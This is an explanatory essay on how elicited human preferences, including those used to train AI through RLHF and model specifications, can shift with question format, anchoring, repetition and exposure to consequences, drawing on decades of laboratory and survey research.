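# Whether Elicited Human Preferences Change When People See the Consequences

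## Elicited preferences and the ways an answer can change

An elicited preference is one that a person states because somebody asked. Researchers use the word elicitation whether people choose between two options, give a rating, answer a survey or take part in a long public discussion. Economists elicit preferences to value cleaner air, and doctors elicit them to choose between treatments. AI developers now do it on a large scale. They ask people which of two chatbot replies is better, or how a chatbot ought to behave, and use the answers to train and govern their systems. Usually each person answers once, quickly, before the answer has had any consequences.

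A person may not give the same answer after seeing the consequences. A changed answer is hard to interpret because a record of the choice looks the same whatever the reason for the change. The person may have learned a fact, come to feel differently about an outcome, or simply be thinking about one outcome more than before.

### How AI developers collect judgments

Most of these judgments enter AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already respond to users' questions. They then collect human judgments of its outputs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which output people would prefer. In the last step, the language model generates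 answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. These scores replace direct human judgments in the last step, and they reflect whatever influenced people's answers when the judgments were collected.

An annotator, often a paid worker, typically reads a prompt with two candidate replies and marks which is better and by how much. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so annotators could not declare a tie, but it used only which reply won, not by how much, to train the reward model. Some developers also collect scores from 1 to 5, or a thumbs up or down from ordinary users. As Lambert points out, the winning reply only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong. Annotators also work under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026),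 a textbook, warns that they may reward confident wrong answers.

Language models now do part of this judging. Lambert writes that academic groups get comparable results from AI-generated preference labels, but that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders don't know what mix of human and AI labels is used to train the newest models.

People's judgments also reach AI systems through written rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. *Collective alignment* (2025) explains how OpenAI compared the Spec with public opinion by recruiting about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. For each of 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects, participants ranked four candidate replies and explained their ranking. OpenAI also asked them to score written criteria for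 a good reply from -10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the existing Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some of those.

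Other consultations ask about priorities directly. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes one that the Collective Intelligence Project ran with OpenAI as a committed audience. Participants compared pairs of statements about what making AI safe should involve and could add statements of their own.

None of the participants in OpenAI's ranking exercise saw what a rule would do once it was in force. OpenAI acknowledges that people judged each behavior in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that the researchers did not take the final proposals back to them. The company writes that finding out what participants thought of a change would require asking them about the change itself and its downstream effects on the model.

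### The Bradley-Terry formula and the value behind the answer

To get from comparisons to scores, developers need a rule that links the value of a reply to the chance that someone picks it. Most use the Bradley-Terry model. If replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices by making the total penalty as small as possible. The penalty for each pair is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the reward model gave to the reply the person chose. If the model gave that reply an 88% chance, the penalty is about 0.13. If it gave 12%,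 the penalty is about 2.1.

Anyone who uses the formula this way assumes, as Lambert states, that each item has a latent strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. On this view, the value exists before the question is asked, and more data will average out the random error in the answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, break this assumption into separate claims: that the annotator has a preference about the reply, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They think the assumption is reasonable for many tasks, particularly where one reply is clearly better. It requires annotators who share an understanding of what they are judging and whose views persist, and an interface that does not distort their answers. Questions about harm, neutrality or emotional support meet those conditions less often.

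The formula fails when preferences form a cycle. A person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A because a different attribute stands out in each pair, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) covers this case and a related one, in which there are different types of annotators and pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal what the types are.

Drift in preferences matters more here. Reinforcement learning developed around fixed rewards, and Lambert objects that human preferences keep changing with experience, possibly even within one long labeling session. A reward model scores only the prompt and the reply, so it can't account for when the person answered or what they had just seen.

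### What an answer reports: stored, constructed or discovered preferences

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires that Tversky and Thaler had used to make a point about values. One umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them."

The first two umpires both believe that people answer by reporting a stored preference, and disagree only about how well people can read it. Economists have traditionally built on this view. It implies a testable requirement, which Slovic calls invariance, that neither the description of the options nor the method of asking should change which one a person prefers.

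Slovic argues that when choices are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, people construct their preferences when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent, rather than consulting a "master list." Many experiments support him by showing that equivalent questions can produce different rankings. If he is right, survey designers help create the answers they collect. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore concluded in 1993 that designers should work as architects, building a defensible expression of value, rather than as archaeologists uncovering one that already exists.

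Constructed preferences need not be arbitrary. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people build preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, which can be much more durable than any one choice. Other answers are non-attitudes, given by people who have no opinion but reply anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues place responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about values, through constructed preferences, which carry some, to settled preferences.

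A third account is that people have tastes but must find out what they are. The economist Charles Plott proposed this in 1996 as the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people come to understand what they want through reflection and practice. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2018) models a shopper who learns her taste for a good only by consuming a meaningful amount of it. Trying something new means giving up something familiar, so she never tries some goods. Her remaining mistakes tend to be underestimates, because she buys the goods she overrates and learns her real taste for them, but doesn't buy the ones she underrates. The paper's online experiment, with fictitious goods whose values participants had to learn, produced the same pattern.

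The model implies that consistent choices don't prove a real preference. The shopper's choices eventually settle because she stops experimenting, whether or not she has discovered her tastes.

Practice can also lead people to settle on a value they picked up from others. In *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, Tufano (2008) randomly assigned 200 students to separate markets, where they bid over six rounds on the payment they would need to drink a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade. Students' bids moved towards the price in their own market, and market membership accounted for 17% of the variation in bids in the first round and 57% in the last. If repetition only revealed preferences the students already had, random assignment should have left average bids about equal across markets. This is one experiment with an unusual drink, but its results are hard to reconcile with that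 explanation.

Many researchers take the middle position that people construct their preferences while they are new to a choice (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999, *Constructing Stable Preferences*). Most people are new to the question of how a chatbot should behave.

### Beliefs, values and attention

All three accounts leave room for an answer to change once consequences come into view. To see how, it helps to write the value of an option as a sum over the outcomes it might lead to:

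$$V(\text{option}) = \sum_{o} p(o)\, v(o),$$

where $p(o)$ is the probability the person gives to outcome $o$ and $v(o)$ is how good or bad that outcome is to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the standard link from this sum to behavior: the probability of a choice is proportional to $e^{\beta V}$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with $\beta V$ as the score. A single score therefore contains both what someone believes will happen and how much they care, already multiplied together.

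Showing people consequences can change the probabilities they assign to outcomes or the values they place on them. It can also change how much attention each outcome gets, so that an outcome's weight in the decision differs from the probability the person would state. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) observed in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that people give extra weight to sure things and to improbable events, compared with events of moderate probability.

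Suppose a risky option yields +10 if it succeeds and -20 if it fails, and a safe option yields 5 for certain. Someone who believes the risky option fails 5% of the time values it at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, and chooses it. Either of two displays can reverse that choice.

| What the person has seen | Believed failure rate | Value of failure | Value of risky option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
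| Nothing | 5% | -20 | 8.5 | Risky |
| The correct failure rate | 30% | -20 | 1 | Safe |
| A vivid depiction of failure | 5% | -100 | 4.5 | Safe |

The person who learned the correct rate feels the same about failure as before, while the person who watched the vivid depiction has learned nothing about how often failure happens. A change in attention alone could also have led to the safe choice. Someone who still believes the failure rate is 5% and still values failure at -20, but gives failure a fifth of the weight in the decision, gets 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 and also chooses the safe option.

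The recorded answer, "safe," does not distinguish these people, and recording the strength of the preference would not be enough either. If the depiction had made failure feel like -170, the risky option would have been worth 1, the same as under the correct rate, and no number of repeated choices between these two options would reveal the difference. More generally, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that choices alone, even combined with a preference for simple explanations, cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences.

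Further questions help. The interviewer could ask what failure rate the person has in mind, or offer a new gamble with the same outcomes and a stated failure rate of 10%. Someone who still values failure at -20 would value that gamble at 7 and accept it over the safe 5, while someone who now values failure at -100 would value it at -1 and refuse. A dataset that records only the winner of one comparison can't include these further answers.

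A change in values also doesn't always mean that somebody has misled the person. Delaney and colleagues distinguish learning about circumstances from learning about one's own tastes, and the vivid depiction might have taught the person about their tastes. If failure really would feel like -100, the person's original value of -20 was wrong. If the feeling came from how the depiction was edited and fades within a week, the developer has stored an answer that the person no longer holds. Changes in beliefs carry a similar risk, since a display that falsely gave the rate as 30% would produce the same switch as an accurate one.

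### Four things that "seeing the consequences" can mean

"Seeing the consequences" can refer to quite different experiences. The simplest is reading a sentence that describes what failure would involve. People may learn something new about what is at stake, but someone had to choose which outcome to describe, and without a rate, readers can't tell how often to expect it.

A distribution of outcomes, such as a grid of 100 figures with 30 shaded, shows the rate. It is the most direct way to correct the 5% in the example, but it conveys little about what the outcome is like for the people the shaded figures represent.

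A simulated case follows one course of events in detail. A person can write it, or a world model (a model that predicts what would happen after an action) can generate it. The detail can teach people what an outcome involves, but they can learn little from one case about how often that outcome occurs. What they see also depends heavily on how the case is selected. If the true failure rate is 5%, cases drawn at random would show success to 19 viewers in 20, while a designer who always picks a failure would show every viewer the rare outcome.

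A real outcome doesn't have to be simulated, but it arrives after the decision and is still a single case. It also invites outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. If the failure rate is 30%, the risky option is worth only 1 on average, so the safe option, worth 5, is the better advice. Yet seven in ten people who take the risk will see +10, compare it with the safe 5, and say the risk was the better choice. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on those comparisons would score the risky option higher.

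## Laboratory evidence that questions shape preferences

People can change their answer when a question is asked in a different form, even if they have seen no consequences and learned nothing new. Psychologists showed this in the early 1970s, mostly with small gambles. Gambles suit this purpose because the experimenter can state every outcome and probability in advance, so new information can't explain why a person contradicts an earlier answer.

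### Choosing a bet and naming its price

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, started from something they had noticed in earlier work. The odds had the most influence on which bet people chose, while the sums of money had the most influence on the price people put on a bet. They predicted that, with the right pair of bets, a person would choose one and put a higher price on the other. This is one of their pairs:

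| | Likely bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 99% | 33% |
| Prize | \$4 | \$16 |
| Loss otherwise | \$1 | \$2 |
| Average result | \$3.95 | \$3.94 |

The bets are worth almost the same on average. Somebody choosing between them can compare them directly and see that the likely bet has far better odds and a smaller loss. Somebody pricing the long shot alone tends to start from the \$16 prize and adjust downwards. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people adjust crudely. Some subtract a fixed sum, and others multiply the prize by the chance of winning and ignore the loss. Multiplying gives \$5.28 for the long shot and \$3.96 for the likely bet, so a person who does this can choose the likely bet and still ask more for the long shot. Researchers call this contradiction a preference reversal.

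In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose a bet from each pair, spent about an hour on other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket for each bet. All the bets were imaginary. Of these students, 127 (73%) reversed at every opportunity: whenever they had chosen the likely bet, they later asked more for the long shot. Across all the students and six pairs of bets, the answers fell out like this:

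| | Asked more for the likely bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likely bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Nearly all the contradictions went in the predicted direction, and the students weren't indifferent between the bets. They had rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and their choices of the likely bet averaged 3.1 whether they later contradicted or upheld them.

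Careless answering can't produce this table. Suppose that each student truly prefers one bet and sometimes misreports it, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. Let $p$ be the probability that the true favorite is the likely bet, and let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the four shares in the table, read across the rows. The error rates cancel, which leaves

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad-bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}.$$

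The left side can't exceed 0.25, its value when $p$ is one half. In the table, the right side is about 0.29, and Lichtenstein and Slovic also got impossible values in their other two experiments.

The effect persisted when real money was at stake. In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. They made each choice three times and set each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before each final one. Six students reversed their preferences at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes.

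In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) then took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran it and players bet their own money. Forty-four people finished at least one game, including seven casino dealers. Players chose the likely bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they priced the long shot higher. When they chose the long shot, they priced the likely bet higher only 10% of the time.

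The researchers also used the casino game to answer the objection that people might ask high prices for long shots out of a bargaining habit, or because they enjoy playing the bet and want to keep it. They added bets that lose money on average, which players could pay the dealer to take away. With these bets, either tendency would work against a reversal. In 112 cases, players chose the bet with the large but unlikely loss. In 85 of those, they later offered more to get rid of that bet than the one they had turned down. This part of the evidence is weaker, since the researchers had to leave out 182 of the 530 pairs, mostly because the player had priced one bet as attractive and the other as unattractive.

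The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' methods were to blame. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed ways to explain the effect away, including weak incentives, confusion, and the possibility that students distrust experimenters who are psychologists. They designed an experiment to rule these out, but the reversals persisted. Students who played for real money reversed at least as often as students who did not. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott accepts that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but he still defends it on the ground that no alternative accomplishes as much.

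### How the format changes the weights

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's remaining experiment, students used different information to choose between bets than to price them, although they had the same facts both times. The 66 students saw 49 pairs of bets with varying prizes and losses. They chose a bet from each pair and also stated the most they would pay to play each bet. The extra amount they could lose on the long shot predicted which bet they chose (a correlation of 0.82 across the pairs) but had no such effect on their prices. The relative size of the long shot's prize predicted which bet they priced higher (0.55) but had almost no relation to their choices (-0.03).

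The casino paper's proposed explanation is that people give more weight to information that comes in the same units as their answer, an effect psychologists now call compatibility. Unlike a probability, a prize in dollars converts directly into a price in dollars. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that, for the same reason, a used-car buyer making a counteroffer may give too much weight to the seller's asking price and too little to the car's condition.

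Suppose one road-safety plan saves more lives and another costs less. A researcher can ask people to pick a plan, or to fill in the cost at which the two would be equally good, a task known as matching. Compared with people who match, people who pick are more likely to favor the option that is better on the most important attribute, here presumably lives saved. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* attributes this bias to what each task requires. People who pick have to find a difference between the options, which they can do by looking at the most important attribute, while people who match have to make the options equal.

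People's preferences can change depending on whether they see the options together or separately, even when the rating scale is the same. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, recount an experiment by Hsee and colleagues with two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who assessed the candidates separately thought better of the first, probably because they couldn't tell whether 1,000 jobs was a lot. People who saw them side by side preferred the second. AI developers collect both comparisons of two replies and ratings of single replies. These could rank the same replies in opposite orders if a strength of one reply is hard to judge without seeing another.

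Payne, Bettman and Johnson fit such results into a broader theory in *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993). They argue that people have several strategies for making decisions and choose among them based on the effort and accuracy a task requires. Changing the task's format makes some strategies easier than others, and so changes which attributes affect the decision. Slovic points out the difficulty this creates for measuring preferences. If different procedures rank the options differently, it is unclear in what sense a preference exists at all.

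### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

A question can also contain a number that influences the answer, an effect called anchoring. Ariely and colleagues showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might determine whether they bought the product. Students whose digits were in the highest fifth of the class offered \$56 on average for the keyboard, compared with \$16 for those in the lowest fifth.

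Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. The overall level of the prices a person will pay is arbitrary, but the prices are sensible relative to one another, so they seem to reflect a stable preference.

The students may not have known how good the keyboard was, so the researchers next tested something people could experience in full before pricing it. They had 132 people at MIT listen to a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. One group was then asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, another was asked about 50 cents, and a third got no such question. Everyone then went through nine rounds, naming the payment they would need to hear 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the sound. They heard it, and got paid, whenever their price was low enough. The 10-cent group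 asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. Both groups asked for more when the sound was longer. Their prices did not converge over the nine rounds, even though everyone had heard the sound before naming a price.

The first number people see seems to matter most. In another experiment, participants priced three different unpleasant sounds, considering a different number before each one. One group considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other considered them in reverse. By the third sound, both groups had seen the same three numbers, but the group that started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents and the group that started at 10 asked for 45. The second group would have asked for more if the latest number had the most influence. Ariely and colleagues conclude that people treat their first answer as a precedent and keep later answers consistent with it. If so, an annotator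 who is consistent throughout a session may only be following whatever influenced the first few judgments.

Bidding in a market did not correct the prices either. When groups of six to eight people bid against each other for the chance to earn money by listening, the bids within each group converged, but the groups that had started from different numbers stayed apart. For the longest sound, bids averaged 67 cents after the low anchor and \$2.11 after the high one. Tufano's students, who priced a drink of vinegar and Lucozade, similarly converged on the price in their own market.

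Researchers disagree about how large these effects are. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the nine-round sound experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The high anchor raised the average price from 19.6 to 25.2 euro cents, a 29% increase, compared with 50% in the original study. Chance could easily have produced an increase this large (p = 0.25). The increase also depended on counting every price above 100 cents as 101, as the original researchers had done. Without that adjustment, the averages were practically identical, at 27.9 cents for the low anchor and 27.8 for the high one.

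Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, objected that this replication was too imprecise to contradict the original result. Nearly half of the Bologna prices were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor could not reduce them much, and the data were compatible both with no effect and with a sizable one. Simonsohn also repeats the social security experiment with his own students every year, and the post reports that another team reproduced it with real purchases. Maniadis and colleagues themselves warn against concluding much from one small experiment. They wanted to compare the two datasets directly, but the data from the original sound experiment no longer exist.

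*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, finds that a high anchor raises answers by about 0.8 standard deviations on average compared with a low one. This large effect remains after correction for publication bias, but it shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number and when participants have money at stake. Both conditions held in the keyboard experiment, so a threefold difference in price is probably close to the largest effect anchoring can produce. Anchors that seem to carry information, such as a suggested price, are a more realistic concern.

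### Evidence for a preference beneath the answers

Some of the best evidence that people do have underlying preferences comes from the same anchoring experiments. In a version with longer sounds and payments ten times as high, Ariely and colleagues used social security digits as the anchor, and participants with high digits asked for \$5.76 on average, compared with \$3.55 for the rest. Participants then ranked the sound among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or having a blood test. The digits had no detectable effect on the ranking. People apparently knew how unpleasant the sound was but didn't know how to turn that into dollars. Money can't be the whole problem, though, because Maniadis and colleagues note that a further experiment in the original series found anchoring even when people traded one experience directly for another.

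Plott responded to the laboratory results with the discovered preference hypothesis. Plott's *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) begins by explaining that economists study individuals to understand markets, committees and other groups, and have mostly taken little interest in what goes on in people's heads. A person's first answer to a strange question is not very important for that purpose. Plott expects such answers to be impulsive until people have practiced with something at stake and seen the results.

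In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List tested the effect of trading experience at a sports-card show rather than in a laboratory. He gave each participant one of two souvenirs at random and offered to swap it for the other. If people kept whichever souvenir they preferred, about half would swap. Ordinary collectors swapped much less often. Economists call this reluctance to part with one's possessions the endowment effect. Professional dealers swapped close to half the time, and collectors who traded a lot behaved more like dealers.

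People without this reluctance may be more likely to become dealers, so the comparison can't fully separate experience from selection. It also concerns the endowment effect, not preference reversals. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such anomalies are permanent. Feedback may explain why it differs from the results of the sound auctions. A dealer who overvalues stock loses money on it, whereas a student who asks too much for hearing a noise has no way to find out. Most annotators also lack feedback, because they never learn what became of the reply they marked as better.

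In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson accepts that context influences many choices but thinks researchers have concentrated on the parts of preference most likely to move. He argues that people also have inherent preferences, even for things they have never tried, which become apparent through experience. Someone shopping for a pillow may choose "medium" because it sits between soft and firm. That choice is constructed, but whether the person sleeps well on the pillow doesn't depend on the label. Simonson's argument is therefore a reason to ask people again after they have experienced the outcome. Experience may not remove the influence of the original question, though, since people in the sound experiments who had heard the sound repeatedly still gave prices that depended on the anchor.

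### When people see their own contradictions

If two conflicting answers come from a single preference, a person who sees the conflict should be able to say which answer was the mistake. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this by interviewing the 11 students who had reversed their preferences while playing for real money. The interviewer explained the contradiction and pressed harder when students would not change an answer. Six students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after they saw how someone could exploit them, and two never changed an answer.

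A transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released shows how the exploitation works. The student had three times chosen an almost certain win of 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600, but had priced the likely bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein walked him through a series of trades based on his own answers:

1. He buys the long shot from her for 550 points, which is what he thinks it is worth.
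2. He swaps it for the likely bet, which he would rather play.
3. He sells her the likely bet for 401 points, one more than his price.

He now has no bet and 149 fewer points, and she can start again. Economists call this a money pump. The student followed it easily, joked about his reasoning, and agreed that he might change something.

But he could not find an answer he was willing to change. Lowering his price for the long shot to 399 would be "just to make myself look rational," since he would not actually sell it for that. Switching his choice would also be wrong, because he would still be happier playing the likely bet. He had explained earlier that he priced the likely bet at 400 only because it could not pay more, and that he would have priced it higher if he could. He may have had a clear preference for near-certainty all along, which he could express by choosing a bet but not by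 pricing one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic do not report whether the nine students who gave way changed their prices or their choices. Some of them may have changed an answer just to end the conversation, since the interviewer pressed them harder and harder.

Slovic and Tversky avoided one-sided pressure in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They used a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In its standard version, a person first chooses between \$1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The person then chooses between an 11% chance of \$1 million and a 10% chance of \$5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of \$5 million in the second.

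The conflict is easier to see with 100 lottery tickets. Whichever option the person picks, 89 of the tickets pay \$1 million in the first part and nothing in the second. In both parts, the person is choosing between \$1 million on each of the other 11 tickets and \$5 million on ten of them with nothing on the last. The statistician Leonard Savage held that tickets that pay the same either way should not affect the decision, so anyone who takes the certain million in the first part should also take the 11% chance of \$1 million in the second.

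Slovic and Tversky gave participants an argument against their choices, whether these followed Savage's rule or broke it, and let them choose again. Most people kept their original answers, and those who changed them did not move towards the rule overall. Many participants evidently broke the rule deliberately because they cared about certainty, and they still cared about it after reading why Savage thought they should not.

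*When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, reached a result more favorable to consistency by asking about the rules first. Participants said which rules they wanted their decisions to satisfy, such as transitivity, which forbids preferences that form a cycle. Real money depended on their answers. Participants then chose between lotteries, saw where their choices broke a rule they had adopted, and could change the choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone. Most wanted to follow the standard rules, and many who broke one revised, more often by changing their choices than by dropping the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered rules that required the opposite behavior. Far fewer people wanted those, so participants were not just agreeing to any rule they were shown.

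The order of the questions may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had endorsed the rule before they learned that they had broken it, and the anchoring experiments show that people tend to keep later answers consistent with earlier ones. But the revisions also suggest that some people are more committed to a general principle than to any single choice between lotteries, and see the choice as the mistake when the two conflict.

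Requiring consistency still doesn't show which preference a person holds. The student with the 550-point price could have satisfied transitivity by lowering that price or by choosing the long shot, and the rule doesn't favor either change. He would probably have revised his answers differently if an interviewer had asked him to reconsider his prices rather than his choices.

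## How stable moral judgments and AI feedback are when the question is repeated

In the laboratory experiments, people's answers changed when the form of the question changed. A simpler test is to ask the same person the same question again. If the wording is the same and the person has learned nothing in between, neither the format nor new information can explain a different answer.

Repeating a question also gives researchers a baseline for how many people change their answers anyway. Without it, a researcher who shows people an outcome before asking again may attribute every change to that outcome.

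### The same two patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people online for a first study and 82 for a second, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients between left and right and reordered their features to make people less likely to recognize a pair. Many participants dropped out, and the results cover the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who answered at least 300 questions.

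Three of the repeated pairs in each study were easy, because nearly everything favored one patient. Over 99% of all answers to these pairs named the same patient, and individuals almost never changed their minds. The researchers chose the other three pairs to divide people. This one split the second group almost evenly:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
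| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |
| Share of all answers | 52.9% | 47.1% |

Response stability is the percentage of times a person gives their own most frequent answer to a repeated question. It averaged 86.4% for this pair, and 85.8% and 87.9% for the other two controversial pairs in the second study. It was 89.7% for the only pair in the first study that really divided people. On these four pairs, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time on average, although the paper's abstract gives a wider range of 10% to 18%. Some people split their answers to a pair evenly between the two patients and others always chose the same one, but only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were consistent on all six pairs.

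Stability can't fall below 50%. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would score about 59% over twenty askings, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. A score of 86% is well above that chance level.

Inattention doesn't explain the changes well. Boerstler and colleagues discarded every session in which a participant failed an attention check, for example by giving the kidney to someone whose life it would shorten. In the second study, participants were also asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Participants also took longer when they gave their less usual answer, whereas careless people would presumably answer quickly. For the pair in the table, they averaged 13.7 seconds for the less usual answer and 9.1 seconds for the more usual one.

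The number of differences between the patients doesn't seem to explain much either. One of the easy pairs differed on all five features, like the controversial ones, and its stability was 99%. How close the decision was mattered more. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, and scored both patients with those weights. Answers tended to be less stable when the gap between the two scores was smaller, with a correlation of 0.43 across the controversial pairs.

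### Weak preferences and missing ones

Suppose a person picks patient A in 85% of askings. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two patients' scores is the logarithm of the odds:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73.$$

That is a clear preference for A. Yet if the person answers just twice, and the two answers are independent, the chance that they disagree is

$$2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15 = 25.5\%.$$

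About a quarter of such people would seem to have changed their minds even though their preferences had not changed. A study that measures preferences before and after people see an outcome therefore needs a control group that answers twice without seeing it. If 30% of the first group and 25% of the control group switch, seeing the outcome accounts for only about 5 percentage points of the switching.

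Single answers also don't show whether a split comes from disagreement between people or from individual indecision. If 85% of annotators would always choose A and 15% would always choose B, a reward model trained on one answer from each would learn the same gap of 1.73, even though no annotator would ever contradict themselves. Only repeating the question can tell the two situations apart. In the kidney study, answers to the pair in the table divided 53 to 47, while individuals were 86% stable, so the split came mostly from disagreement between people and much less from indecision.

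A person who picks each patient half the time is harder to interpret. This person might have weighed everything and be indifferent, or the answers might be non-attitudes, meaning that no opinion lies behind them. The political scientist Philip Converse made the second possibility famous in 1964 by comparing the answers that the same Americans gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, a person's earlier and later answers were only weakly correlated. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, many respondents answered essentially at random, which suggested that they had no stable attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can greatly change the distribution of answers.

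Later work offers ways to tell non-attitudes from indifference. A non-attitude doesn't predict what a person does or fit with their answers to related questions. Someone who is indifferent between two patients should reliably choose A once A stands to gain another ten years of life, whereas someone with no opinion has no reason to. By that test, the kidney participants had real preferences, because their choices were nearly unanimous and almost never changed when all the features favored the same patient.

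John Zaller's 1992 account of public opinion falls between these two. He proposed that people hold many considerations about a topic, some of which conflict, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. On this view, a person who answers one way 85% of the time and the other way 15% of the time has no single true answer. The mixture accurately describes the person, so a developer who treats the 15% as mistakes discards part of what that person thinks.

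Boerstler and colleagues accept that an indifferent person could give different answers at different times without any change in how they decide. They object that the patients are not indifferent to the result, and they want AI tools to model when a person has no clear preference instead of recording whichever answer the person gave that day.

### Do people change how they decide?

Answers could also vary because people use different rules on different days. To check, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each session and used it to predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. Taken at face value, the second study's results mean that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with other people. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people.

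Much of that result comes from the method, though, because 60 choices are not many to train a model on. When the researchers ran the same procedure on a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule without error, the session models still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. Real people's inconsistency therefore accounts for only about nine of the roughly twenty points of disagreement. Those nine points don't prove that anybody's rule changed, because a person who applies one rule but wavers on close calls would also produce models that differ.

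Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of 1,410 participants, they analyzed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, held about two days apart. Each patient now had eight features, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Their answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favored one patient, and much less stable when the features were evenly divided. As in the earlier study, answers were less stable when the two patients were nearly equal by the participant's own weights. They were also less stable among people who took more features into account and, to a lesser degree, among those who deliberated longer.

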